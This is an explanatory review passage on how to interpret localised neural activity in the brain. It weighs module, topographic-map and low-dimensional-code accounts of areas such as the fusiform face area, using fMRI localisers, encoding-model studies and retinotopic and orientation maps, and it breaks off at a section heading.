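# Modules, Topographic Maps and Low-Dimensional Codes: Three Readings of Localised Neural Activity

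## What the three readings claim

A picture of a face makes some patches of the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet of tissue that covers the brain, much more active than others. A picture of a street or a printed word does the same for different patches. The patch that neuroscientists have studied most lies in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe. In brain scans, it responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects.

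Hardly anyone disputes that observation, but researchers interpret the organisation behind it in three ways. Some take the patch to be a module, a discrete region of neurons specialised for faces, with a clear boundary and neighbouring regions that have unrelated specialities. Others take it to be part of a map in which the best stimulus changes in an orderly way across the cortical surface, and the patch is where faces happen to fall on that map. A third group considers the joint activity of many neurons, regardless of their location, and treats it as a low-dimensional code that varies along a few continuous properties, such as how animate or how rounded an object is. On this reading, faces evoke a strong response because they have high values on the properties to which that patch responds.

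The three readings interpret the weaker response to other objects differently. If a chair evokes half the response that a face does, a defender of the module can treat the response to the chair as a useless by-product. On the map reading, it reflects how far chairs are from faces on whatever property the map is organised by. On the low-dimensional reading, it is a measurement of the chair. Researchers now also apply these readings to artificial neural networks, but the terms come from work on the brain.

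### What scanners and electrodes measure

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the oxygen in blood. When neurons become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygenated blood than the tissue uses, and the scanner detects the surplus as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. According to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, the signal peaks about four to five seconds after the stimulus, and fMRI studies typically use voxels (the smallest volumes a scan measures) several millimetres across. A voxel that size can hold hundreds of thousands of neurons.

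Electrodes measure neural activity more directly than BOLD does. A neuron sends its output as spikes, brief electrical pulses that a fine electrode beside it can count. The same electrode also picks up the local field potential, the combined electrical signal from currents at the surrounding synapses, which mostly reflects the input the tissue receives and how it processes that input locally. *Neurophysiological, metabolic and cellular compartments that drive neurovascular coupling and neuroimaging signals* recounts experiments that combined scanning and recording in the visual cortex of anaesthetised monkeys. BOLD correlated with both signals, but slightly better with the field potential than with spiking. During long stimulation the spiking died down, and only the field potential still predicted the blood response. So a patch that is bright for faces in a scan does a lot of face-related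 processing and usually, though not necessarily, sends a face-related output. Direct recordings could settle the matter for people too, but they are rare. They usually come from patients with epilepsy that drugs do not control, as Ojemann, Ramsey and Ojemann (2013) point out in *Relation between functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and single neuron*.

A voxel also averages over many neurons. Selectivity appears in a scan only if many neurons in one place share it, and for that reason *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain* warns against inferring the selectivity of single neurons from fMRI. As a made-up example, suppose that the signal follows the average firing rate. A voxel in which every neuron fires 20 spikes a second to faces and 10 to other objects gives a ratio of two to one. So does a voxel in which half the neurons fire 20 to faces and none to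 anything else, while the other half fire 20 to everything. The two voxels give the same signal, although only the second contains neurons that respond exclusively to faces.

A neuron's "tuning" is the way its response changes as the stimulus changes. Its preferred stimulus is the one that evokes the strongest response among those the experimenter tried, so a neuron that "prefers" faces in a set of faces, cars and shoes might respond even more to a stimulus the experimenter didn't try.

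Researchers describe the activity of many neurons at once using an activity space, which has one axis per neuron. For example, the firing rates of 100 neurons at one moment are the coordinates of a point in a space with 100 axes. The point moves as the stimulus changes. The more similar the firing patterns that two stimuli evoke, the closer together their points are. The space does not show where each neuron is in the brain.

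### The glide-or-jump test

Op de Beeck, Haushofer and Kanwisher (2008), in *Interpreting fMRI data*, asked whether neighbouring specialised regions are separate modules or parts of a larger map, and gave definitions that researchers can use in experiments. In a map, the preferred stimulus changes in an orderly way across the cortical surface. A module is a discrete region of similarly tuned neurons with a clear boundary, and the preferred stimuli on its two sides have no particular relation to each other.

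Given these definitions, researchers can test for a map or modules by changing a stimulus in small steps and tracking where on the cortex activity is highest. If the tissue forms a map of the property that is changing, the peak moves continuously across the surface. If it consists of modules, the peak stays in one place for a while, fades, and reappears elsewhere without crossing the tissue in between. The clearest example of continuous movement is in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. As a small spot of light moves steadily across the visual field, the peak of activity moves steadily across the cortical surface.

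Blur can spoil the test, because a scan spreads the activity at each point over its surroundings. The blurred responses of two true modules, side by side, can be treated as bell-shaped curves of the same width. If the centres of the curves are no more than two standard deviations apart, their sum has a single peak, whatever their relative heights. As one module fades and the other takes over, that peak slides from the first centre to the second. With a blur of 5 millimetres (the width of the curve at half its height), this happens for any two modules up to about 4 millimetres apart, so an observed glide over a short distance is weak evidence for a map. A real map can also appear to jump if the stimuli differ so much that the peak crosses a good part of the map between one stimulus and the next.

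The test is harder still to apply to categories, because there is no natural series from a face to a hand as there is for position in the visual field or the orientation of a line. A computer can blend one picture into the other, but the blends halfway along look like neither. A weak response to them could mean that the cortex between the two patches specialises in something else, or only that the blends don't depict anything. Someone also has to decide which stimuli count as neighbours. A face and a hand are close together if the series runs from living to non-living things, but far apart if it runs from round to elongated ones. A jump along one series doesn't rule out a glide along another, so the test can rule out maps only one property at a time, and a defender of maps can always propose a different property.

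There is a further question that the border alone does not answer, and Op de Beeck and his co-authors treated it separately: which functional property defines the map or module? A patch with a perfectly sharp edge might be a module for faces, or for rounded shapes with dark spots in the upper half, which faces usually are. (Their own proposal, in which overlapping maps of simple features add up to discrete regions selective for complex stimuli, gives each side part of what it wants.)

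### Fodor's richer sense of "module"

The word "module" has an older and more demanding use in the philosophy of psychology. Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) described modules as mental systems that take in a certain kind of information and deliver a certain kind of result. It listed nine features of such systems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) discusses one by one. A system counts as modular if it has most of the nine to an appreciable degree.

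Four of them come up often in arguments about faces. A system is domain-specific if it deals with a restricted subject matter, such as faces or speech. Its operation is mandatory if the right stimulus starts it whether or not the person wants it to; an English speaker, for example, cannot hear English as mere noise. It has a characteristic development if it appears at a typical age and in a typical order, because experience triggers its development rather than teaching it. It is encapsulated if, while it works, it can use only its own input and its own store of information, not the rest of what the person knows. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even after one has measured them. Fodor considered encapsulation the most important mark and used it to explain several of the others (for instance, a system that uses little information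 can be fast).

His remaining marks are speed, fairly simple outputs, intermediate steps that are closed to introspection, fixed neural architecture and characteristic patterns of breakdown. The last two concern the brain. In prosopagnosia a person loses the ability to recognise faces, sometimes with little else wrong, which is the kind of selective loss Fodor's account predicts. In the encyclopedia's terms, localisation is "strong" when a system occupies a fairly circumscribed amount of circuitry that serves no other system, though the circuitry need not be in one piece.

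So something can be a module in either sense without being one in the other. A face-recognition system could be encapsulated, automatic and early to develop while its neurons lie scattered over several areas, none with a sharp edge. A patch with a sharp edge could still draw on memory and expectation, or have become specialised through years of looking at faces. No scan of where activity peaks gives direct evidence for or against encapsulation, and psychologists still disagree about whether ordinary vision is encapsulated at all.

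Later authors loosened the term. Peter Carruthers dropped encapsulation in Fodor's strict sense. In *Modularity in cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) argued that the core of the idea is functional specialisation, and that much criticism of modules misses this point because it is directed at Fodor's list. Under their definition, almost any patch with a function counts as a module, including part of a map. The anatomical definition is more useful for the face patch because a map can fail to meet it. But showing that a region is a module in the anatomical sense does not establish whether it has the other properties on Fodor's list.

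### Low-dimensional codes and three meanings of "dimension"

A population of neurons has a low-dimensional code when far fewer variables than neurons are enough to describe its activity. The standard example is movement. Tens of millions of neurons in the primary motor cortex control at most hundreds of muscles, as *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* notes, so the activity of many of those neurons must rise and fall together. The points in activity space then occupy only a small part of it, lying on or near a curve or surface that researchers call a manifold.

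"Dimension" has at least three meanings here, and they are easy to confuse. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) distinguish two of them in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables that can specify a position on the manifold. The embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the manifold.

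A ring shows the difference. Let θ be the direction an animal is facing, and let one neuron fire in proportion to 1 + cos θ and another in proportion to 1 + sin θ. As the animal turns all the way around, the point in activity space traces a circle. θ alone determines where the point is on the circle, but a circle doesn't fit on a straight line, so it needs two axes. Now add a neuron that fires in proportion to 1 + cos 2θ, which peaks at two opposite directions. The ring bends out of its plane like the rim of a saddle and needs three axes, but the point's position on it still depends only on θ. If each neuron in a large population fires only for a narrow range of directions, the ring twists into many more axes, but θ is still the only variable.

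Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a similar pattern in real neurons, which Chaudhuri and colleagues found in the head-direction cells of mice. The firing of these cells depends on which way the head points. Their activity lay on a ring, and the position on the ring matched the animal's heading, but the ring was so twisted that its embedding dimension was much larger than one.

The third meaning is the number of features that a person can name and interpret, such as animacy or size, and it need not match either of the other counts. If activity fills a plane, an analyst can draw the plane's two axes at any angle and describe the activity equally well, so neither axis need correspond to animacy. According to Jazayeri and Ostojic, Low and colleagues found a manifold with about three intrinsic dimensions and a much larger embedding dimension in recordings from the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex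 of mice, areas that track an animal's location. Two of the intrinsic dimensions corresponded to the animal's position in space. The same data could therefore be said to have two, three or many dimensions, depending on which meaning is used.

The number of dimensions is also unsettled. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, report that studies of simple trained tasks tend to find about ten dimensions or fewer, while studies with rich stimuli or loosely structured tasks often find many more. They attribute part of the conflict to the common methods, which count straight axes and so overstate the number of variables when a manifold curves. But their own method, which they designed to cope with curvature, still gave a high number for the responses of mouse visual cortex to a large set of natural images, so data can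 contradict the hypothesis that a code is low-dimensional.

The choice of stimuli can also limit the number of dimensions an experiment finds. The average responses to faces, bodies, scenes and words are four points, which span at most three linear dimensions however many neurons are recorded. Finding three dimensions with four categories is therefore not evidence that the neural code is low-dimensional.

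The claim that neurons in the face patch describe faces along a few dimensions, such as the width of the face or the height of the brow, is compatible with the patch being a module. The low-dimensional reading competes with the modular one only if it claims that a few dimensions describe all objects, including faces, and that faces merely have extreme values on them.

### Where neurons sit and what format they use

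Maps and modules describe how preferences are laid out on the cortical surface, whereas a low-dimensional code describes the format in which a population represents things. Moving every neuron in a patch to a random place, with its tuning intact, would destroy any map or module but leave the cloud of points in activity space exactly the same, because the axes don't record where the neurons are.

Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to lines and edges of particular orientations. In cats and monkeys, their preferred orientations change smoothly across most of the surface, with some abrupt breaks. In mice, neurons with different preferred orientations are intermingled, with no such map. Yet Jazayeri and Ostojic show that the responses of mouse visual cortex to striped patterns still follow a single circular variable, the orientation of the stripes.

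Layout does not determine format either. If every neuron's tuning narrows while its position and preferred direction stay the same, the map does not change, but describing the ring takes more axes.

The three readings can therefore be combined in several ways. A sharply bounded face module could contain neurons that describe faces along a few dimensions. A map could arrange those dimensions across the surface, but the cortical sheet has only two directions, so a map of more than two independent properties has to break or repeat somewhere. A module could also contain a map, or be one of several modules that lie in order along a larger map. Two readings conflict more sharply when they address the same boundary or the same response. For example, the preferred stimuli on the two sides of a border cannot be both unrelated and neighbours in an orderly series, and a face patch's response to a chair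 cannot be both useless to the rest of the brain and part of a code for objects in general.

Activity space can represent something similar to a module, namely a separate group of neurons that carries one kind of information. Jazayeri and Ostojic contrast systems made up of such groups with systems in which the groups partly overlap, so that a single neuron's firing mixes several variables (mixed selectivity). A group devoted to faces would appear in activity space as its own set of axes, but finding out whether its neurons sit together in one patch would still require anatomical data.

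The table gives a plain version of each reading, applied to the face patch. Its row on boundaries needs care because published scans usually colour only the voxels that pass a statistical threshold, which gives even a smooth hill of activity a sharp outline. Raising the threshold shrinks that outline steadily, but the edge of a true module should hardly move until the threshold nears the module's own level of response.

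| | Module | Map | Low-dimensional code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | A sharp edge, in the same place for different comparison objects | No edge except where the map breaks; the outline depends on the threshold | No prediction without an added claim about layout |
| Neighbouring tissue | Prefers stimuli unrelated to faces | Prefers stimuli next to faces on the mapped property | No prediction from the code alone; neighbours may carry the same dimensions with different weights |
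| Non-preferred stimuli | Weak responses that the rest of the brain does not use | Responses fall off gradually with distance from faces on the mapped property | Responses follow each object's values on the shared dimensions and help to identify it |
| Damage | Face recognition suffers and other recognition survives | Faces suffer most, and similar stimuli suffer somewhat | Judgements that depend on the lost dimensions suffer in every category, unless other neurons carry the same dimensions |

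## Brain-scan experiments that compare categories

Most of the evidence for modules comes from one experimental design. In the first step, called the localiser, researchers show a person in a scanner pictures from several categories and find the cortex that responds more to one category than to the others. They then measure how that cortex responds to new pictures. In *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led* (2017), Nancy Kanwisher, whose group described several of the areas below, credits the influence of her first paper on the face area more to this method than to the findings.

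### How a localiser works

A typical localiser for faces takes a few minutes. The participant sees about 16 seconds of face photographs, roughly one a second, then a block of object photographs, then a blank screen, and the blocks repeat in varying order. Because the blood response is slow, the responses to successive pictures in a block add up to a plateau, which is easier to detect than the response to one picture. Participants often press a button whenever a picture repeats, which keeps them looking at the less interesting categories too.

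A separate regression for each voxel estimates how far its signal rises above the blank-screen level while a person views faces (F) and while they view objects (O). The difference F − O is the contrast, and dividing it by its standard error gives a t value. Voxels whose t exceeds a threshold count as face-selective, and researchers define the cluster of them in the expected part of the fusiform gyrus as that person's face area. They locate the area in each person individually because its position varies slightly between brains, so a group average would mix one person's face area with the tissue next to another's.

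Researchers use some of the scans to select the area's voxels and the rest to measure its response, because using the same data for both would exaggerate the response. Suppose 50,000 voxels have no preference for any category, and one in a thousand passes the selection threshold by chance. About 50 voxels pass. Their average t is about 3.4 in the data used to select them, which looks like a solid preference for faces, but about zero in fresh data. Selection also exaggerates the response of voxels with a real preference, though by less, because some of them pass partly due to noise.

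Researchers who compare categories in brain scans often report the result as a ratio. A common rule of thumb, which Mahon (2023) describes, is to call a region specific if its response to one type of stimulus is at least twice its response to any other. The ratio depends on the baseline, though. If faces raise the signal by 2 per cent over a blank screen and objects raise it by 1 per cent, the ratio is two. If the baseline is instead a textured pattern that raises the signal by half a per cent over a blank screen, the same responses give a ratio of three.

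### Areas for faces, places, bodies and words

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, found a region in the fusiform gyrus that responded more to faces than to assorted objects in 12 of 15 participants. They then tested other explanations for this preference. In each of five participants, the region responded more to intact two-tone faces than to scrambled ones, so brightness and contrast weren't the cause. It also responded more to faces than to houses, although each set contained many examples of a single category. In five other participants, it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to human hands, which counts against a general preference for living things or human bodies. This difference remained when the participants had to watch for repeated pictures, so it wasn't simply due to people paying more attention to faces.

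Later tests showed that the preference is broad. Tong (2000) found equally strong responses to human, cat and cartoon faces, which have little in common as images. Covering the eyes made no difference, while eyes alone evoked a weaker response than a whole face. Front and profile views evoked equally strong responses, but the response declined as the head turned away from the viewer. The equal responses suggest a detector for the category "face". The decline fits a simple yes-or-no detector less well, though a head seen from behind is a poor example of a face.

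The parahippocampal place area, further towards the middle of the brain's underside, responds to scenes, only weakly to single objects, and not at all to faces. Photographs of empty rooms evoke as much activity as photographs of the same rooms with furniture, and more than twice as much as the furniture on a blank background. Rearranging the walls and floor so that they no longer enclose a space reduces the response. Its discoverers concluded that the area encodes the layout of the surroundings, which is a more specific claim than that it responds to scenes.

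The extrastriate body area, on the outer side of the brain, responds to bodies and body parts, including line drawings and stick figures, and much less to faces. The visual word form area lies in the left hemisphere, not far from the fusiform face area, and responds to printed words whether they appear to the left or the right of where the reader is looking. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors could not read until recently, so this area cannot have evolved for reading. If the word area is a module in the anatomical sense, then modules can arise through learning.

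The four areas and their labels might only reflect which categories researchers happened to test. Downing, Chan and colleagues (2006), in *Domain specificity in visual cortex*, therefore scanned 12 people while they looked at scenes and 19 categories of objects. The face, place and body areas each responded significantly more to their own category than to the next-highest one. A supposed tool area, so named because it responded more to tools than to animals, did not respond significantly more to tools than to some other things, such as fruit and vegetables. The researchers found no new region with strong selectivity.

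The scarcity of such areas is an argument for modules. If every category had its own hot spot, the hot spots would show little more than that different pictures evoke different activity. Having only a few areas, for things that matter a great deal to people, looks more like specialisation. But a map or a low-dimensional code can also produce just a few peaks if only a few categories have extreme values on the properties it uses.

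### Searching for an image that breaks the selectivity

No matter how many categories an experimenter tests, some untested picture might drive the face area more strongly than any face does. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) searched for such a picture in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*. They scanned four people for about ten hours each, showing each of 185 natural images at least 20 times. They then built an encoding model for each area, which predicts the area's response to an image from a weighted sum of the image's features. The features came from an artificial neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects.

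Predictions correlated with measured responses at about 0.82 on average, for images and a participant not used to fit the weights. Ordinary people's ratings of how well each picture exemplified a face, body or scene correlated with the responses at only 0.64. So the areas respond to something more detailed than category membership, even when membership is treated as a matter of degree.

The team ran millions of images through the models and also used them to generate images intended to activate each area as strongly as possible. The images with the highest predicted responses all clearly belonged to the expected category. Even one chair or clock near the top of the face area's list would have cast serious doubt on calling it the face area. However, the search depends on the models, which could fail to predict the response to an image unlike any of the 185.

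Two other results from the same experiment fit a strict modular reading less well. First, the models predicted differences between individual images within every category, including the non-preferred ones, with an average correlation of 0.56. The face area's weak responses to non-faces are therefore not just noise, although this does not show that the rest of the brain uses them. Studies of patterns across many voxels address that question more directly. Second, networks trained on a wide range of images predicted the areas better than networks trained on a single domain such as faces. If the face area extracted only features peculiar to faces, a face-trained network might be expected to predict its responses at least as well.

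Areas that correctly share a label, such as "body area", can also differ in what they do. *Encoding models uncover fine-grained feature selectivity for bodies, hands and tools* used the same approach with three participants over six sessions. The models kept their category preferences across millions of new images, but models of two areas selective for the same category were sensitive to different features. These differences were consistent with the areas' locations and hemispheres.

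The cleanest case from this design may come from outside vision. Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues locate the brain's language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. This picks out patches in the temporal and frontal lobes, usually on the left, that respond to both speech and writing but little to arithmetic, music or difficult memory tasks. In the frontal lobe, these patches sit directly beside tissue with almost the opposite profile, which becomes more active as nearly any kind of task gets harder. The tissue on either side of the border has unrelated preferences, as the anatomical definition of a module requires. Group averages had blurred the two together, and the division emerged when the researchers located the patches in each person separately. The network as a whole is a module in a looser sense, since it consists of several separate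 patches.

### Faces or expertise?

We usually recognise a chair as a chair but a face as a particular person, and nearly everyone has practised telling faces apart since infancy. On the expertise account, the fusiform area specialises in distinguishing the members of any category whose members share the same basic layout, and it responds to faces because most people are face experts. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists supporting results for cars, birds, chess, Digimon cartoon characters and Greebles, which are artificial objects invented for training studies. In bird and car experts, for instance, the face area in the right hemisphere responded more to the objects of expertise, and people's scores on a separate recognition test predicted the difference between its responses to birds and to cars.

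In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher and Yovel (2006) defended the view that face perception has its own cortical network, which few if any other functions share. They pointed out that expertise has only small effects in the face area, that some experiments find no effect, and that expertise can increase responses more in neighbouring cortex that responds to objects in general. If the face area were specialised for expertise, one would expect the largest effect there.

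Researchers used Greebles to test whether expertise activates the fusiform face area, because nobody is an expert in them before training. But Greebles have a symmetrical body with a few protruding parts, and look a bit like faces. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result of appropriate expertise training or caused by Greebles' face likeness?* discusses a later training experiment with eight people. Even before training, their face area responded more to upright than to upside-down Greebles, as it does with faces. The experimenters took this to mean that people saw Greebles as faces all along. Their opponents reply that the training differed from the original training, and that a stronger response to upright pictures is weak evidence of face processing.

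In experiments outside the scanner, turning a picture upside down harms recognition more for faces than for most other things. An early study found a similar effect when dog experts looked at dogs, but a later one failed to replicate it. *Beyond perceptual expertise*, a review that mentions both studies, argues that the dispute focuses too much on the face area. Expertise also changes activity throughout visual cortex and in parietal and frontal areas, and the changes depend on whether the expert is attending to the objects. On this view, a bird expert's stronger response to birds partly reflects interest in birds.

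The task can affect how strongly the face area responds to different categories. In *Individuating faces and common objects produces equal responses in putative face-processing areas*, participants judged whether two successive pictures showed the same individual face, object or wristwatch. The face area, which the experimenters had located during passive viewing, responded equally to all three. This is evidence against treating the usual two-to-one ratio of face to object responses as a fixed property of the tissue. The area may still do a different job for wristwatches than for faces, because effort and attention could raise a weak response without making it useful.

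The evidence that experience and attention modestly affect the face area is stronger than the evidence that the area is specialised for expertise rather than faces. This dispute also has less to do with maps and modules than it first appears, because a sharply bounded region for expert recognition would still be a module.

### Edges that come from the analysis

The outline of a patch in a published scan depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose that t peaks at 10 and falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 millimetres. A threshold of 3 gives a patch about 9 millimetres in radius, a threshold of 5 gives about 7, and a threshold of 8 gives about 4. Scanning for twice as long raises t everywhere by about 40 per cent, so at a threshold of 3 the patch grows to nearly 11 millimetres in radius even though the brain has not changed.

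The borders of an activated region also depend on the comparison used. McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, showed faces within a changing display of either meaningless patterns or common objects. Faces activated fusiform regions in both hemispheres when shown among patterns, but only a small region on the right when shown among objects. Flowers also activated both sides when shown among patterns, but did not activate either side when shown among objects. The larger region evidently responds to many kinds of object, and only the comparison with objects isolates the part that distinguishes faces from them.

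Defenders of modules can point to how steeply selectivity falls at a region's border, rather than to the region's outline. *Location and spatial profile of category-specific regions in human extrastriate cortex* (2006) reports that selectivity drops quite sharply outside the standard borders of the face and place areas. This is evidence against a very gentle gradient, but the scanner's blur limits what else it can show. With a blur of 5 millimetres, even a perfectly sharp edge appears as a slope that takes more than 5 millimetres to fall from 90 to 10 per cent of its full height. A real gradient a few millimetres wide would look much the same. Here too, the border has to come from separate data, because applying a threshold to noisy measurements creates a drop at the edge through selection alone.

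Finer voxels can distinguish some areas that overlap in ordinary scans. In the fusiform gyrus, for example, the face area and a body-selective patch largely separate into neighbouring patches at higher resolution. The border between them supports the modular reading. But faces and bodies are related, and a map that places living things together would also put them side by side.

### Categories chosen in advance

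A localiser can find areas only for categories that the experimenter thought to include. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains high-resolution scans of eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. The photographs were not chosen to test a theory of category selectivity, which made a different approach possible.

Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, used these scans to train artificial networks from scratch to predict voxel activity from images. To find out what the networks had learned, they ran them on separate images in which every pixel carries labels such as "sky" or "head". The best match was heads for the face area, people for the body area and signboards for the word area. The familiar preferences therefore emerged even though training used no category labels. When the researchers trained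 a network on voxels from the whole ventral visual pathway, the route along the underside of the brain that supports recognition, the categories that activated the most voxels were faces, bodies, text and food. They found no sign of areas for the thousands of other concepts in their dictionary.

Food is the most recent addition to that list. In 2022 and 2023, several groups using the same dataset found responses to food, next to the face-selective areas, that they could not explain by simple colour, shape or texture. The earlier survey of 20 categories had included fruit and vegetables but found no food area, so its failure to find other areas was weaker evidence against their existence than it seemed at the time.

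It is less clear that "food" is the right description. In a conference talk, *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) compared food with faces, bodies, hands, tools, other manipulable objects, scenes and meaningless spiky objects. They found two food clusters. One lay between the face and scene areas and was sensitive to how cluttered the objects were and, to a lesser extent, to their colour. The other showed neither sensitivity. It was further out on the side of the brain and partly overlapped the areas for tools and other manipulable objects. Hands overlapped with tools in that region but not significantly with food. The researchers suggest that tools and hands share information about which body part performs an action, and that food lacks this information. They conclude that a few visual and action-related dimensions may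 explain the food responses better than a category does. That would also explain why food has two clusters with different properties, but so would two modules that use information about food in different ways.

The same doubt applies to the older areas, because categories also differ in many other properties. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* points out that face areas also respond to curved shapes, warm colours and the centre of the visual field, while scene areas favour straight edges and the periphery. In adults, these preferences are so closely correlated that it is hard to say which one organises the cortex. *The “Parahippocampal Place Area” Responds Preferentially to High Spatial Frequencies* (Rajimehr, Devaney and colleagues, 2011) reports that the human place area and a corresponding area in monkeys respond more to fine detail than to coarse variation in brightness. Pictures of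 rooms and buildings contain many sharp edges, which could account for part of the area's preference for scenes, although edges alone don't obviously explain why rearranging the surfaces of a room weakens the response.

Khosla and Wehbe tested the role of the category itself by retraining the networks for each area without any images that contained the area's preferred category. The units of a network for the face area still mostly preferred faces, even though its training images included none. The area's responses to other images were enough for the network to learn most of what makes faces effective. Khosla and Wehbe infer that the areas are filters for general visual patterns that are most common in the preferred category, rather than machinery specific to it.

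This result is compatible with that of Ratan Murty and colleagues, who took their search to strengthen the case for domain specificity, although the two seem to conflict. Faces can drive an area most strongly even if the features that drive it also occur, more weakly, in other things. The results from the deprived networks count against a strict version of the module, in which the area's responses to non-faces are unrelated to its responses to faces, but they don't settle what the area is for. A system that evolved or learned to recognise faces would also respond a little to a round clock with two dark marks on it, and a network could learn a good deal about faces from enough images of such clocks.

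## Experiments that vary a stimulus gradually

Comparing categories shows where activity peaks, but not how preferences change between peaks. Experiments that vary a stimulus in small steps can show these changes, and they have revealed undisputed maps in the areas that first receive signals from the senses. Researchers have also found gradients in the object areas, but these are weaker, and it isn't obvious that they could explain an area that responds twice as strongly to faces as to other objects.

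### Position in the visual field

The clearest map in the human brain is the layout of the visual field across the primary visual cortex (V1). Researchers call this layout retinotopy because it preserves the order of points on the retina. Each hemisphere covers the opposite half of the visual field. The centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest, takes up much more cortex than an equal area further out.

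To trace the map with fMRI, researchers ask a person to look steadily at a central dot while a textured wedge rotates around it like the hand of a clock. Each voxel's signal rises when the wedge passes over the part of the visual field that drives it. After researchers correct for the slow blood response, the time of the peak gives the direction of that part from the centre. If the wedge takes 32 seconds to go round, a voxel that peaks 8 seconds later than another responds to a direction a quarter of a turn further on. A ring that expands from the dot gives the distance from the centre, or eccentricity, in the same way. To locate participants' visual areas, *Mind captioning*, a study that generated written descriptions from brain activity, showed them colourful textures through moving wedges, rings and bars in eight runs of five minutes each.

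Many researchers now fit a model of each voxel's population receptive field, which is the part of the visual field that drives the voxel's neurons taken together. Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023), in *Low-level tuning biases in higher visual cortex reflect the semantic informativeness*, use the usual form, a round, bell-shaped hill:

g(x, y) = exp(−[(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²] / 2σ²)

The hill's centre is at (x₀, y₀) and its width is σ. To predict the response to a moving shape, we add up the values of g over all the points the shape covers at each moment, then smooth the result in time to imitate the blood response. A computer tries many combinations of x₀, y₀ and σ and keeps the one whose prediction best matches the voxel's signal. For example, if a voxel's hill is centred 3 degrees to the right of the dot and has a width of 1 degree, a thin vertical bar drives the voxel most strongly at 3 degrees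 and only about 14 per cent as strongly at 5 degrees.

The preferred direction also shows where one visual area ends and another begins. It shifts towards the vertical from the middle of V1 to the border with V2, then turns back, because V2 contains a mirror image of the map in V1. Two areas can therefore have a definite border even though the neurons on both sides of it prefer the same part of the visual field.

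### Orientation, whiskers and scattered preferences

In *Iso-orientation domains in cat visual cortex are arranged in pinwheel-like patterns*, Bonhoeffer and Grinvald (1991) mapped preferred orientation by filming the small changes in reflected light that accompany activity in exposed cortex. The map was smooth except at certain points, where patches for all the orientations met like the vanes of a pinwheel. The preferred orientation turns through 180 degrees in one circuit of such a point, which brings a line back to its original orientation.

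Maps can also contain sharp edges. In *Functional imaging with cellular resolution reveals precise micro-architecture in visual cortex*, Ohki, Chung and colleagues (2005) watched individual cells using a dye that glows when neurons are active. In cats, neurons that preferred opposite directions of movement lay on either side of borders only one or two cells wide. In rats, neurons had clear orientation preferences, but those with different preferences were intermingled, as they are in mice.

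Van Hooser, Heimel and colleagues (2005), in *Orientation selectivity without orientation maps in visual cortex of a highly visual mammal*, found the same scatter in grey squirrels. Grey squirrels see well and have a large visual cortex, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the missing order in rodents. Rodent visual cortex does have a map of position, so the same tissue can map one property while scattering another.

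The area of a mouse's cortex that receives signals from its whiskers falls between a map and a set of modules. It contains separate clusters of cells, called barrels, which are visible under a microscope and each respond mainly to one whisker. If an experimenter moves one whisker after another along a row, the peak of activity jumps from barrel to barrel, as it would between modules. But the barrels are arranged in rows that match the rows of whiskers on the snout, so neighbouring barrels respond to neighbouring whiskers and have related preferences, as in a map. The jump may also be due more to the whiskers than to the cortex, because there is no whisker halfway between two neighbours for the experimenter to move.

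### Why a flat map has to break or repeat

V1 needs neurons for every orientation at every position, so its flat sheet has to accommodate three properties and cannot keep all similar combinations next to each other. With ten horizontal positions, ten vertical positions and ten orientations, there are 1,000 combinations. If two combinations are similar when they differ by one step in one property, there are 2,800 similar pairs. But 1,000 places on a flat square grid have at most 1,936 pairs of immediate neighbours, so at least 864 of the similar pairs, nearly a third, cannot be immediate neighbours, whatever the layout.

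In V1, preferred position in the visual field changes slowly across the surface, while preferred orientation runs through its whole range about once every millimetre, so the sequence of orientations repeats many times. They could repeat smoothly in parallel stripes, but a pinwheel forces a break in the map. If preferred orientation goes through its full range around a loop and changes smoothly inside it, it must also go through its full range around every smaller loop about the same centre. Neurons preferring all the different orientations are therefore side by side at the centre, so the map cannot be smooth there.

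Durbin and Mitchison (1990), in *A dimension reduction framework for understanding cortical maps*, proposed that these compromises save wiring, because neurons with similar preferences often need to work together and take less wiring to connect when they are close to each other. They tested algorithms that repeatedly adjust a layout so that neighbouring points have similar preferences. In a simple case, the resulting maps came close to using the least possible wiring. When the same algorithms laid out the properties that V1 maps, the results resembled the maps found in V1.

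Objects differ in many more than three ways, so a map of objects would probably have many breaks. That weakens the glide-or-jump test, because a jump between two patches could be a break in a map. It also makes the map reading harder to refute, since its defenders can call any border that counts against it a break. Calling a border a break is only informative if it predicts something else, such as a gradual change of preference on each side of the border, or the same sequence of preferences elsewhere in the cortex.

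### Centre and periphery in the object areas

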